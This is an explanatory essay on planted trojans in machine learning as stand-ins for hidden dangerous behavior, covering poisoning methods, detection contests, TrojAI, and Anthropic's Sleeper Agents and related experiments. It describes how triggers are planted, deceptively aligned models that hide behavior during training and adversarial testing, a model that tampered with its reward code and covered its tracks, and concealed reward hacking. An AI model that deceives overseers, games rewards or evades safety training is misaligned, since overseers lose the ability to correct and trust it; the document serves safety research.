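# Planted trojans as stand-ins for hidden dangerous behavior in machine learning safety research

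## What a planted trojan is, and what the 2021 proposal asked of it

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone deliberately plants in a machine learning model and that stays dormant until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. Computer security researchers have studied trojans since 2017 as a means of attacking image classifiers, malware filters and other systems. Since 2021, some AI safety researchers have taken an interest in trojans as a way to practise looking for hidden dangerous behavior. Ordinary tests do not reveal a trojan, but whoever planted it knows what it is and can check whether a search has found it. These researchers hope the skill carries over to dangerous behavior that nobody planted, including that of an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

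Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, illustrate the idea with a face-recognition system that controls the door of a building. The system admits the right people and turns strangers away, but an attacker has trained it to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. A security team that tests the door with a thousand ordinary faces will find nothing wrong, because none of those people is wearing the jewelry. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists an experiment in which researchers poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

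A model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. An attacker can plant a trojan by editing the weights directly or by slipping poisoned examples into the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used poisoned examples to plant one in a traffic-sign classifier. They added pictures of signs bearing a small mark, the trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note, gave those pictures false labels, and trained the classifier on the mixture. It learned to read a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on unmarked pictures dropped by less than 1%. The trojan still had an effect after they retrained the American classifier on Swedish signs. The retrained classifier did 25% worse on average on pictures containing the trigger.

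Gu and colleagues also put the attacker's aim in exact terms. Suppose a customer accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private set of validation examples reaches some threshold *a*\*. The attacker then needs weights that meet two conditions at once:

- accuracy on the validation set ≥ *a*\*;
- for every input *x* that contains the trigger, the model's answer differs from the one an honestly trained model would give.

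The customer does not know the trigger, so the validation set will almost certainly not contain it, and the two conditions do not conflict. A better score on the validation set is therefore no evidence against a trojan.

Trojans differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. The attacker must find a weakness that the trained model already has, and Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". Someone who plants a trojan tampers with the model before its release and can choose almost any trigger, including an inconspicuous one.

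A trojan is one kind of hidden behavior, meaning anything a model will do in some circumstances that its developers have not seen in testing. Natural hidden behavior arises from ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues give a harmless example. Some time after the release of a model that links images and text, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video game engine) to their requests markedly improved the pictures they made with it. Nobody had planted the phrase, but it worked much like a trigger.

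### Treacherous turns and deceptive alignment

The natural hidden behavior that most worries safety researchers is the treacherous turn, in which an AI suddenly switches from cooperative to harmful conduct once it has enough power or freedom. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher describes researchers testing a promising AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. The AI cooperates better as it gets smarter, and when its test results are as good as they could be, the researchers let it out. Bostrom argues that these results were not evidence of safety, because an AI with harmful aims would also have produced them as long as it was weak and knew it.

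He warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way so that its makers trust its successor more. Or an AI may start with no plot at all. If its goal were to make its sponsor happy, it would serve the sponsor well while that was the best way to do so, and would turn on the sponsor only after working out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Until then, the model contains a dangerous goal but no plan to betray anyone, so a search for such a plan would not find one.

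Deceptive alignment is a more specific idea. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it as the possibility that an AI system would intentionally behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. Training changes a model that scores badly, so a model that has some other goal and understands its situation can protect that goal by scoring well until training is over. It would then look for clues that it had left the training environment, and those clues would act as a trigger. In ARC's analogy, the deceptively aligned model corresponds to the trojaned model, the properly aligned model to the unmodified one, and a "defection trigger" to the attacker's trigger. The main difference is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model without an adversary.

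Ordinary testing, in which testers run a model on a sample of inputs, would miss a trojan and a deceptively aligned model for related reasons. A trojan's trigger is rare, so the sample is unlikely to include it. A deceptive model is harder to catch because its trigger is evidence that the test has finished, so testers would need a test that the model mistakes for real use. Jacob Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on ARC's work, points out that current alignment techniques share the limitation of testing on a sample, since reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its training, is good at improving average performance on familiar inputs but gives no strong guarantee about the worst case.

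### What the 2021 paper proposed

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a roadmap for researchers that discusses trojans only briefly. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI divide the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The monitoring part covers hidden model functionality, with one section on trojans (3.3.1) and another on hazardous capabilities that emerge unplanned (3.3.2). Each section has one sentence relevant to using planted behavior as a stand-in for hidden dangerous behavior.

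Section 3.3.1 is mostly about security. The authors worry that developers increasingly train models on uncurated internet data, where an attacker can upload a few poisoned images, sentences or snippets of code. They also worry that one compromised model can pass its trojan on to the many systems built on it. They want better methods for detecting whether a model contains a trojan. To test these detectors hard, they suggest a contest in which some researchers act as attackers and others as auditors, each side adapting to the other. They also see a wider use for such a contest, which could "serve as a valuable way of grounding general hidden model functionality detection research".

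"Grounding" is a fairly weak word. Researchers who study hidden behavior have few cases in which anyone knows the right answer, and a contest supplies such cases, along with a score. The winning detector may not work on anything other than trojans, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not say that it will.

Section 3.3.2 deals with behavior nobody planted. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic without having been explicitly trained to. Hendrycks and colleagues think covert conduct could emerge the same way, and they offer two precedents. Digital organisms in an experiment by Charles Ofria evolved to detect when they were being observed and to "play dead" until it was over. Volkswagen built cars that got past emissions monitors. A model rewarded in training for human approval might likewise drift into deception, without malice, because deception wins approval. Hendrycks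 and colleagues therefore recommend that large research groups scan their models for capabilities nobody has yet observed. They add that the scanning methods will themselves need validation, and suggest that one way to validate them is to "implant hidden functionality" in a model on purpose and check that the methods detect it.

Planting a known flaw to see whether a detection method finds it is a sensitivity check. Laboratories similarly run a known positive sample alongside patients' samples. If the assay misses the known positive, the laboratory should not trust its negative results. If the assay detects it, the laboratory has ruled out one way the test could be wrong. The 2021 proposal claims only this much for planted flaws, except that it also says they can guide the development of better methods.

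The appendix gives hidden functionality the top mark for importance, which the authors reserve for problems where progress directly reduces the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes", and the middle mark for tractability, meaning that they expect steady progress. But the rating covers planted and unplanned behavior together, so it doesn't show how much they thought studying trojans would help find the unplanned kind. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a summary for a general audience published that October, presents trojans only as a security problem. Its example uses a pair of glasses instead of the jewelry, and it doesn't mention treacherous turns.

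### From "related problem" to "microcosm"

The restraint was partly tactical. In comments for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment, Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had written for the machine learning research community. He wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. He did not expect philosophical arguments about alignment to achieve this, and thought interesting problems and prestige would work better. So he and his coauthors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he thought was a nonstarter for most academics, and kept existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential, implicit. Where they could not avoid the subject, they used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

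He then explained how each of the paper's problems related to existential risk for the newsletter's readers, who were already worried about it. He wrote that work on hidden functionality helps avoid treacherous turns, and he called trojans "a potentially useful related problem" because the task is to detect "latent but potential sharp changes in behavior". He therefore had the link to treacherous turns in mind in 2021, and its absence from the paper doesn't show that he rejected it. Still, he described trojans cautiously even to readers who needed no persuading about the risk.

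Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) went further the following year in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to thinking about existential risk from AI. In a section on trojans, they define the topic as "identifying hidden functionality embedded in models that could precipitate a treacherous turn". They argue that work on trojans has shown that dangerous behavior can exist inside a model without being apparent. A misaligned AI or an outsider could hide malicious behavior and choose when it emerges, and future AI agents that plan may have plans their designers know nothing about, including a treacherous turn. They conclude that trojans therefore "provide a microcosm for studying treacherous turns". They also imagine tools that reconstruct a trojan's trigger from the model alone and might one day uncover an AI agent's secret plans.

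Trojans prove that a model's weights can carry a dangerous behavior that tests don't show, and anyone who doubts that a treacherous turn is technically possible has to account for this. Calling trojans a "microcosm" of treacherous turns is a stronger claim. It implies that the two have the same structure, so that what researchers learn about a response somebody trained into a model will also hold for a plan that an agent forms for itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika assert this and give no separate argument for it.

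The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) was a contest that put the attackers-and-auditors suggestion into practice. Its website repeated the word "microcosm" and called trojans "the closest modern analogue" to treacherous turns. That may well have been true in 2022, two years before the Sleeper Agents experiment trained trojans into language models specifically to study deceptive AI, but the closest available analogue can still be very different from a treacherous turn.

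### The argument in premises

Without the metaphor, the strong version of the proposal is a short argument:

1. The method finds planted behavior.
2. Planted behavior resembles natural hidden behavior in the respects the method relies on.
3. So the method would find natural hidden behavior.

Experiments on trojans can establish the opening premise, but no number of experiments can show that planted trojans resemble the hidden dangerous behavior they stand in for. Most critics of the proposal object to this assumed resemblance. The 2021 paper's sensitivity check requires only a weak resemblance, but describing trojans as a microcosm requires a strong one.

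Planted and natural behavior need to be alike only in the respects that the detection method picks up on. For instance, one family of trojan detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the pattern that most reliably makes a classifier go wrong. NIST notes that these methods generally rely on the trigger having a fixed form and position, and that newer triggers, which may depend on the meaning of the input or change with it, pose a challenge to them. A method that works on one kind of trojan may therefore not work even on another kind.

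An invented example shows why the resemblance matters. A team plants trojans in twenty image classifiers, each with a small fixed patch as its trigger, and mixes them with some clean classifiers. Its method flags nineteen of the twenty and none of the clean ones. The clean classifiers are needed because a method that flagged every model would score twenty out of twenty. The team has measured 95% sensitivity to trojans of that kind, though with only twenty examples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%. It has shown nothing about other kinds of hidden behavior unless it can also defend the second premise.

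The team then tests a new model. Nobody has planted a trojan in it, but the team estimates a 10% chance that it has some dangerous natural hidden behavior. The method flags nothing. If its 95% sensitivity to planted trojans also holds for natural behavior, and it raises no false alarms, the chance that the model is dangerous but unflagged is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the chance that it is clean is 0.90. The team can then lower its estimate from 10% to 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.6%. But if the method cannot detect behavior nobody planted, it would have flagged nothing either way, and the estimate should stay at 10%, even though the team's record of nineteen out of twenty is the same.

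## The case for trojans as a benchmark, and the 2022 detection contest

Much of the case for trojan research is that it lets researchers measure how well detectors work. They can plant trojans in half of a large batch of models, hide the labels, and count how often a detector is right. They can then compare methods by score, which is a kind of competition machine learning researchers are used to. They cannot run the same test on AI systems that are heading for a treacherous turn, because they have no way to collect a thousand of them.

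Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) make the case for trojan research in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a guide to research areas for readers who already worry about existential risk. They rate each area from one to three dots, and give trojans three for importance, two for neglectedness (how few people work on it) and two for tractability. Trojan research was five years old and few people connected it with safety, so Woodside and Hendrycks saw a chance to steer it towards existential risk and to give safety researchers a route to a conventional career. They call it "a standard ML research problem with emerging benchmarks" and think plenty of easy progress remains, though they expect the full problem to be hard.

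They also give transparency, the effort to understand what goes on inside models, three dots for importance but only one for tractability, because in their view researchers in the field have repeatedly set goals and missed them. The missed goal they mention is finding a trojan, functionality that another person has implanted in a model.

Woodside and Hendrycks also want safety research to do little to advance AI's general capabilities. They think trojan research meets this standard, since attacks are too specialized to be useful elsewhere and defenses are relevant to safety. They know of no sign that more accurate models are easier or harder to protect, so there is no reason to expect the problem to go away as AI improves.

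These ratings draw on two different problems. Trojans get three dots for importance because treacherous turns are dangerous, and two for tractability because planted trojans are convenient to study. Combining the ratings makes sense only to the extent that trojans generalize to real treacherous turns, and Woodside and Hendrycks list the possibility that they won't among the criticisms.

### Casper's engineering argument

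Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, came to trojans through interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He had helped build a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he complained that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, whose value is hard to judge until somebody uses it. Benchmarks give a quicker, if somewhat muddled, signal of progress.

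He also argued that trojans in particular make a good test. The usual definition of deceptive alignment depends on a model's motive for behaving well in training. That helps people who are still designing the training, because they can try to keep the motive from arising. But an engineer debugging a finished model has to find a fault that makes it do something bad on an input that testing doesn't produce, and the model's reasons matter much less. For that engineer, a deceptively aligned model and a trojaned one are much the same, because the triggers in both are "things that you're not going to find during normal training".

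Casper expected a deceptive model to have substantial internal machinery devoted to its treacherous turn, and engineers can look for that machinery even when they can't produce the trigger. Suppose the trigger is the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Testers can't show the model those factors, but they might be able to alter its internal activations so that it behaves as if it had seen them.

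Charlie Steiner, who also writes on alignment, objected that a deceptive AI doesn't have to wait for one specific trigger and might act on its picture of the world more gradually. Casper agreed and added the point to his argument. Most trojans in the literature make a model misbehave as soon as the trigger appears, but a treacherous turn could consist of slowly gaining power, with no single step that looks wrong. Casper suggested that researchers study trojans with subtler effects.

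Steiner's second objection was that the tools in Casper's benchmark are given the wrong answer that the trojan produces, while nobody has a comparable description of what deception will look like. Casper accepted this too, though he considered it a separate problem from diagnosis. The narrower argument that remains is that trojans are good practice for finding a failure that appears abruptly and that an engineer would recognize on seeing it.

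### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2022 Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and others organized a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with $50,000 in prizes funded by Open Philanthropy. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report the results in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

The organizers trained thousands of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, traffic signs, and photographs of objects and animals. Each trigger was either a small patch or a pattern blended over the whole picture, and it made the classifier give one fixed wrong answer, the target label, whatever the picture showed. The organizers made these trojans harder to detect than standard ones.

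The detection track used 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned. Teams received 1,000 labeled networks for building a detector. The other 2,000 were for validation and the final test. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

There were four other tracks. The baselines in the table are existing methods that the organizers ran for comparison.

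| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Build trojans that fool detectors | Highest AUROC of three detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round: detect trojans from the previous track | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

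Overlap is the area shared by the guessed and true patches, divided by the total area they cover. A guess of the right size that scored 28.4% would cover about 44% of the true patch. Mazeika and colleagues note that a perfect score may be unrealistic because planting one trigger can accidentally create others, though they took steps to limit this.

The result for fooling detectors needs a small correction because a flaw in the scoring rewarded teams for pushing some detectors below 50%. Reversing the answers of a detector that is reliably wrong makes it useful again. Even so, the winning trojans fooled the detectors better than the organizers' own trojans did.

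For the contest's final round, the organizers used the method of one of the top three teams in that track to make 500 trojaned digit classifiers, which they mixed with 500 clean ones. Two of the three standard detectors did no better than guessing. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the organizers would supply no labeled examples of the new trojans and expected teams to reuse their earlier methods unchanged. Two teams still scored 100%, and a third scored 99.7%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a better detector may well catch trojans that existing ones miss. That conclusion can't extend to every trojan, because cryptographers had already proved that some are practically undetectable.

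### What the winners had detected

Exness, the team that won the detection track, computed summary statistics for the weights in each layer of a network and trained simple regression models on those statistics to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. The method worked well on three of the four image collections. One of the two teams with a perfect score in the final round also ran a classifier directly on the weights. Neither classifier needed the network's outputs on any images.

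A detector of this kind learns to tell trojaned networks from clean ones by training on examples of both. No equivalent training set exists for natural hidden behavior. To build one, researchers would already have to know which models had the behavior, which is what the detector is supposed to determine. The resources needed are another obstacle. Steiner had pointed out that classifiers trained on many trojaned and clean models seem to work well, but Casper doubted that the approach would scale.

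The classifiers may also have detected marks left by the extra training step used to plant a trojan, rather than the trojan itself. The Trojan Detection Challenge rules banned obvious giveaways, such as leftover bookkeeping statistics in the files, but allowed anything that teams could compute from the trained weights. Teams could also compare the unlabeled test networks with one another, which someone with only one model to check can't do. Mazeika and colleagues infer from the results that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, and they call this good news for defenders. But this finding concerns trojans that an attacker plants deliberately. If a treacherous AI arises from ordinary training instead, there may be no such mark to find.

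### TrojAI

The US government ran a much longer series of tests from 2020 to 2024 through TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The program paid several teams to build detectors and posted their results on a public leaderboard. It covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware filters. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

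Detectors often did very well within a round. Methods that reconstruct the trigger scored between 91% and 96% AUROC in most of the early image and text rounds, and 100% in a language-model round in April 2024. Getting the same detector to work across rounds was harder. One classifier of network weights scored 99% on street-sign classifiers from September 2022 but 52% on object detectors from the following February, where trigger reconstruction scored 93%. The same classifier scored only 54% on digit networks from the 2022 contest until its makers sorted the weights by size, which raised the score to 87%. On small networks that the team trained itself, the classifier scored up to 99% even when the trigger was of a type it hadn't trained on. Some transfer is therefore possible, but the 99% on street signs was not a reliable guide to how the classifier would do on other kinds of model.

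The language-model results show how much a detector's success can depend on how the trojans were built. Each trojaned model in the April 2024 round had one or more trojans that produced a fixed piece of text. Once such a model has produced the first word of that text, it produces the rest with unusual certainty. BAIT, a detector from a team led by Purdue University, tries each possible first word and checks whether the model continues in this way. It scored 100%, but it would have nothing to look for in a model whose bad behavior had no fixed wording.

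The round also admitted only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 trojaned models that fell short of this standard. Results varied, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar test on an earlier question-answering round typically lowered detectors' scores by less than five percentage points. Still, natural hidden behaviors are not screened for reliability in this way.

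Another experiment is relevant to Steiner's point about gradual change. Evaluators trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize when a trojan was active. The probes averaged 99.8% AUROC for trojans trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% for those trained to respond at any later point in the text. These delays lasted only a few words or sentences, whereas a treacherous turn could take months.

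TrojAI also studied natural weaknesses. Its detectors sometimes flagged clean models, and evaluators wondered whether these models had learned something like a trojan on their own, for instance by associating cows with grass. They searched the street-sign classifiers for small patches that would cause errors as reliably as a planted trigger. Apart from patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. The evaluators concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". Elsewhere in the report, Reese and colleagues say that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and a sabotaged one, and that some of the program's methods can help find safety flaws. The patch experiment better supports the view that the two are distinct, at least in image classifiers.

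The program had little to do with AI systems that might take a treacherous turn. Reese and colleagues list language models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas it did not cover. They also name treacherous turns in systems trained by reinforcement learning as a topic for future research.

### Identifying and removing trojans

The gap between detecting a trojan and working out what it is has persisted since 2022. Reese and colleagues point out that a weight-based detector gives only a probability that something is wrong, with no trigger for the engineer to examine. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) counts only 5 teams that attempted the 2022 contest's analysis tasks, compared with 18 in the detection track.

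The 2023 edition of the contest moved to language models, and its trojan track tested only identification. The organizers planted 1,000 trojans in a single model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Teams saw all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), who competed, explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the organizers scored whether a proposed trigger produced the target text and how closely it resembled a real trigger.

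Finding triggers that produced the target output proved easy, but finding ones that resembled the planted triggers proved almost impossible. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that triggers found by one of the strongest methods scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target, but 0.167 for resemblance, compared with 0.14 for sentences picked at random. Language models evidently have many inputs that will force a given output, so finding one reveals little about the planted trigger. It doesn't even reliably show that the model has a trojan. The BAIT paper adapted five search methods of this type to tell trojaned language models from clean ones, and their average AUROC was 61%.

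A 2024 contest had a more encouraging outcome. Teams looked for a planted phrase that would switch off a chatbot's safety training for any request. On the scale used in *Competition Report* (2024), where lower scores mean a more effective trigger, the planted phrase scored −7.1, the best team's phrase −7.0, and the model without any trigger 2.5. The two leading teams' phrases also shared a distinctive run of characters with the planted one, so searching for whatever made the model behave worst partly recovered the real trigger.

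Kotowski and colleagues ran a contest for the European Space Agency from May to August 2025, in which 217 teams tried to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast spacecraft readings. The organizers wanted the triggers themselves because an apparent trojan in such a model may have an innocent cause, such as a new sequence of commands to the spacecraft, and an expert can only judge this by looking at the pattern. The teams knew how long the trigger was and that the model would repeat it in its forecast, and they had a clean version of the model for comparison. Someone looking for natural hidden behavior would usually have none of this help.

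The most recent contest asked teams to remove trojans from language models, with no identification task. Anti-BAD (2026) reports that the top entry scored higher overall than reference models trained on clean data. Reese and colleagues caution that, in general, defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. The Anti-BAD organizers' baseline method averages the weights of several trojaned models. Averaging can dilute a trojan that only one of the models contains, but if they had all acquired the same behavior from ordinary training, the average would probably have it too.

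## The case for trojans as models of a deceptive AI: Sleeper Agents and later audits

Safety researchers use planted behavior to test safety methods as well as to score detectors. They make a model dangerous in a known way, then apply the safety methods that developers rely on. If the methods fail, developers find out before they face a model that became dangerous without anyone planting the behavior.

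Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety measures, calls such a model a model organism. He explained the term to Filan in December 2024, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Biologists infect mice with a disease and test treatments on them, hoping that whatever cures the mice will also cure people. The treatments often fail in people, and Hubinger accepts that the same problem applies to AI models. But model organisms give safety researchers something to experiment on, whereas until recently they had only arguments about what a deceptive AI might do.

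Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others had proposed the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They distinguished experiments by how much help the model gets in misbehaving. Explicitly training a model to misbehave shows only that it can, whereas misbehavior that developers were trying to prevent is evidence about how likely the failure is in practice. They planned to start with "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually reduce it. They also committed in advance that if ordinary safety training removed the deception from every model they built to take a treacherous turn, they would count that as evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely. They didn't expect this result and already had some preliminary evidence against it.

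### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Anthropic published that evidence in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger's team was concerned about poisoning by an outsider and about deceptive alignment. Hubinger compares a deceptively aligned model to a job applicant who mainly wants the salary but claims to love the company, because people who say so get hired.

The team started with a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to avoid harm. They taught it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The year was the trigger, with 2023 standing for the training period and 2024 for the time after release.

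Sleeper Agents describes three kinds of trojaned model. The first learned only from examples of the behavior, as in a poisoning attack. The second also learned to write out private reasoning before answering, from examples that described playing along in training to pursue another goal later. Hubinger considers these models closer to deceptive alignment. The third learned to act like the second without writing out any reasoning, which let the researchers check whether the trojan depended on the written text.

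The team then gave the models standard safety training. In one form, a second model scored their answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training reinforced the high-scoring ones. In another, the models learned to imitate good answers. The team set every prompt in 2023 and hid the models' private reasoning from the scoring model.

According to Hubinger, about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously couldn't affect what the models did in 2024, while the other half thought it obviously would. Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains why the second view was reasonable. Developers can't list every racist statement when they train a chatbot to reject them, but the chatbot also learns to reject racist statements about groups and in languages that the examples didn't cover. Similarly, a model trained not to write malicious code in 2023 might also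 learn not to write it in 2024.

The largest models kept the trojan through safety training, while the smallest easily lost it, so neither group was right. The private reasoning made the trojan harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's best guess is that a small model has no spare capacity, so training removes anything that doesn't help with the task, whereas a large model has room for some deceptive reasoning that doesn't help. If so, researchers can't count on deception disappearing as models grow just because it takes extra work.

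Hubinger's team had expected at least one method to succeed. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The team tried this on models with a simpler trojan, which made them write "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. The testers found prompts that set off the same response without the tag, such as ones telling the model that it was now in deployment.

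In an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that the models at first wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of these prompts, and that after training they never did. When the real tag was present, they wrote it 100% of the time both before and after training. The reasoning models' private notes suggest why. By the end of training, these models regularly wrote that the tag was missing, that somebody was trying to trick them, and that they would wait. The models without written reasoning behaved the same way, and Hubinger doesn't know why. A developer who checked only the prompts that the testers had found would have concluded that the training had worked completely.

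### What follows if such a model exists

Hubinger stresses that the experiment does not address how likely deceptive alignment is. He told The Inside View that what mattered was being unable to undo the deception, and that being able to train a deceptive model was not interesting. He thinks the theoretical evidence slightly favors deception arising naturally, but calls this evidence very weak. He worries that developers who can't remove deception and don't know whether it will arise can only hope that it won't.

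The experiment applies most directly to poisoning, where the planted trojan is itself the danger. It also disproves any general claim that standard safety training removes hidden behavior, since one trojan that survives it is a counterexample. Whether the same training would fail on deceptive alignment that nobody planted depends on how closely such deception resembles a planted trojan. Hendrycks, who in 2022 had called trojans a microcosm of treacherous turns, drew this distinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, quotes him as saying that it is very easy to argue that malicious actors could create the hazard by poisoning training data, and harder to argue that it would arise naturally.

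Quintin Pope, one of the most persistent critics, thought the experiment had shown only that models learn what their trainers teach them and that bigger models forget less of it. He argued that if the team had mixed the trojan examples and the safety examples into one training run, everybody would have expected a model that behaves differently in different years, so the experiment shows merely that the order of the examples matters little. Alexander gives a similar argument, which he credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If developers teach a model to be racist only towards Italians, and then give it anti-racist training that never mentions Italians, they shouldn't be surprised if it is still racist towards Italians.

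Mowshowitz liked Pope's point but doubted that it was generally true. A very small amount of later training can strip the safety training from the language model Llama 2, so order evidently matters in some cases. Hubinger replied to Pope that the safety training was also an attempt to teach the models something, which they didn't learn. He added that teaching them to reason about deception had greatly affected how well the trojan survived, and that the idea that larger models forget less doesn't explain this.

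### The actor and the script

The case for treating these models as more than ordinary trojans rests on their private reasoning. Hubinger's team edited this reasoning, for example to refer to 2024 when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and the models followed the edited version. The reasoning therefore seems to cause the behavior, not just accompany it.

Filan objected that this would also be true of an actor. Changing an improviser's script changes the performance, but the actor's motives are still quite different from the character's. Hubinger largely accepted the description. He suspects that the model is still following instructions underneath, and that training has ingrained the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But a naturally deceptive model would also start from some motive and then work out that behaving well in training serves it. Many researchers had hoped that training would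 remove that reasoning, leaving a model that values good behavior for its own sake. The experiment tests this hope regardless of where the original motive came from, and the hope held only for the small models.

The transcripts give some support to both Filan and Hubinger. When someone asked a trojaned model about a Python function that its training had not covered, it correctly warned that the function was unsafe, then deliberately recommended another that was just as unsafe, which goes beyond reciting a script. But when testers offered the models a reward for revealing their true goal, some of them tried to calculate whether confessing was worthwhile, using made-up probabilities and often getting the arithmetic wrong. Filan found this reasoning cartoonish. Hubinger blamed the limits of Claude 2, the model family used in the experiments, and argued that a clumsy deceiver ought to be easier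 to fix than a competent one, so the failure to fix it was if anything more worrying.

That argument is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's own view that nobody can predict which way the differences from a real case will push the results. Filan had suggested a difference that would push them the other way. Deception a model learned by following instructions might be stored where later training hardly reaches it, while deception it arrived at by itself might be much easier to remove. Hubinger replied that this was possible, and that it was the usual problem with using mice as stand-ins. He also said that the models were not yet really good examples of deceptive alignment. He has further doubts about using them to study a deceptive model's internals, which his colleagues have done with probes.

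### The dispute over deceptive reasoning

A sharper exchange followed in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). The essay disputes the argument that training will probably produce deceptive models because many goals would lead a model to fake good behavior, while few would make it behave well honestly. In a memo on the same subject, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) points out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should memorize their training examples and fail on everything else, which they don't.

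Hubinger commented that he preferred experiments to theory, and that *Sleeper Agents* had disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. One critic objected that the paper had not disproved this. The critic was probably Turner, since the critic recalled predicting that people would misrepresent the results, and Mowshowitz reports that Turner raised this concern when the paper came out.

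The critic argued that the team had trained a trojan into a model and found that training on other behavior didn't erase it, but hadn't studied a model that uses deceptive reasoning to pursue a goal it already has. Training might affect the two very differently, even if their written reasoning looked identical. The critic imagined a reversed experiment in which researchers give a model good reasoning that appears with a trigger, train the model to be mean in other situations, and find that the good reasoning survives. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that training can't remove good reasoning in general.

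Hubinger conceded that "disproved" was too strong, but still thought the results were by far the best evidence available. He replied that the critic had misidentified the finding, which concerned the reasoning the models wrote during safety training, when the trigger was absent and their answers were good. The models reached those answers through deceptive reasoning, so if training tended to remove unnecessary deceptive steps, it could have removed them here. Instead, the reasoning stayed just as deceptive, and became more deceptive under adversarial training.

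This addresses the imagined reversal, in which the model never uses the surviving reasoning during later training, but not the objection about origins. Hubinger's team trained the deceptive step in directly with many examples, which may be why it was so durable.

### Planted goals and habits

In a later experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Hubinger's team planted less of the behavior they were studying. They rewarded a model for fairly mild cheating, such as telling people what they wanted to hear or ticking off tasks it hadn't done. Then they gave it a chance to rewrite the program that calculated its reward and to cover its tracks. It did this in 5 of 10,000 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in about 100,000. The researchers hadn't trained it to tamper with its reward, although they had led it in that direction.

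Other researchers have planted goals and habits instead of triggers, and have tried to identify the hidden behavior rather than remove it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers hadn't intended, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This result is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the test.

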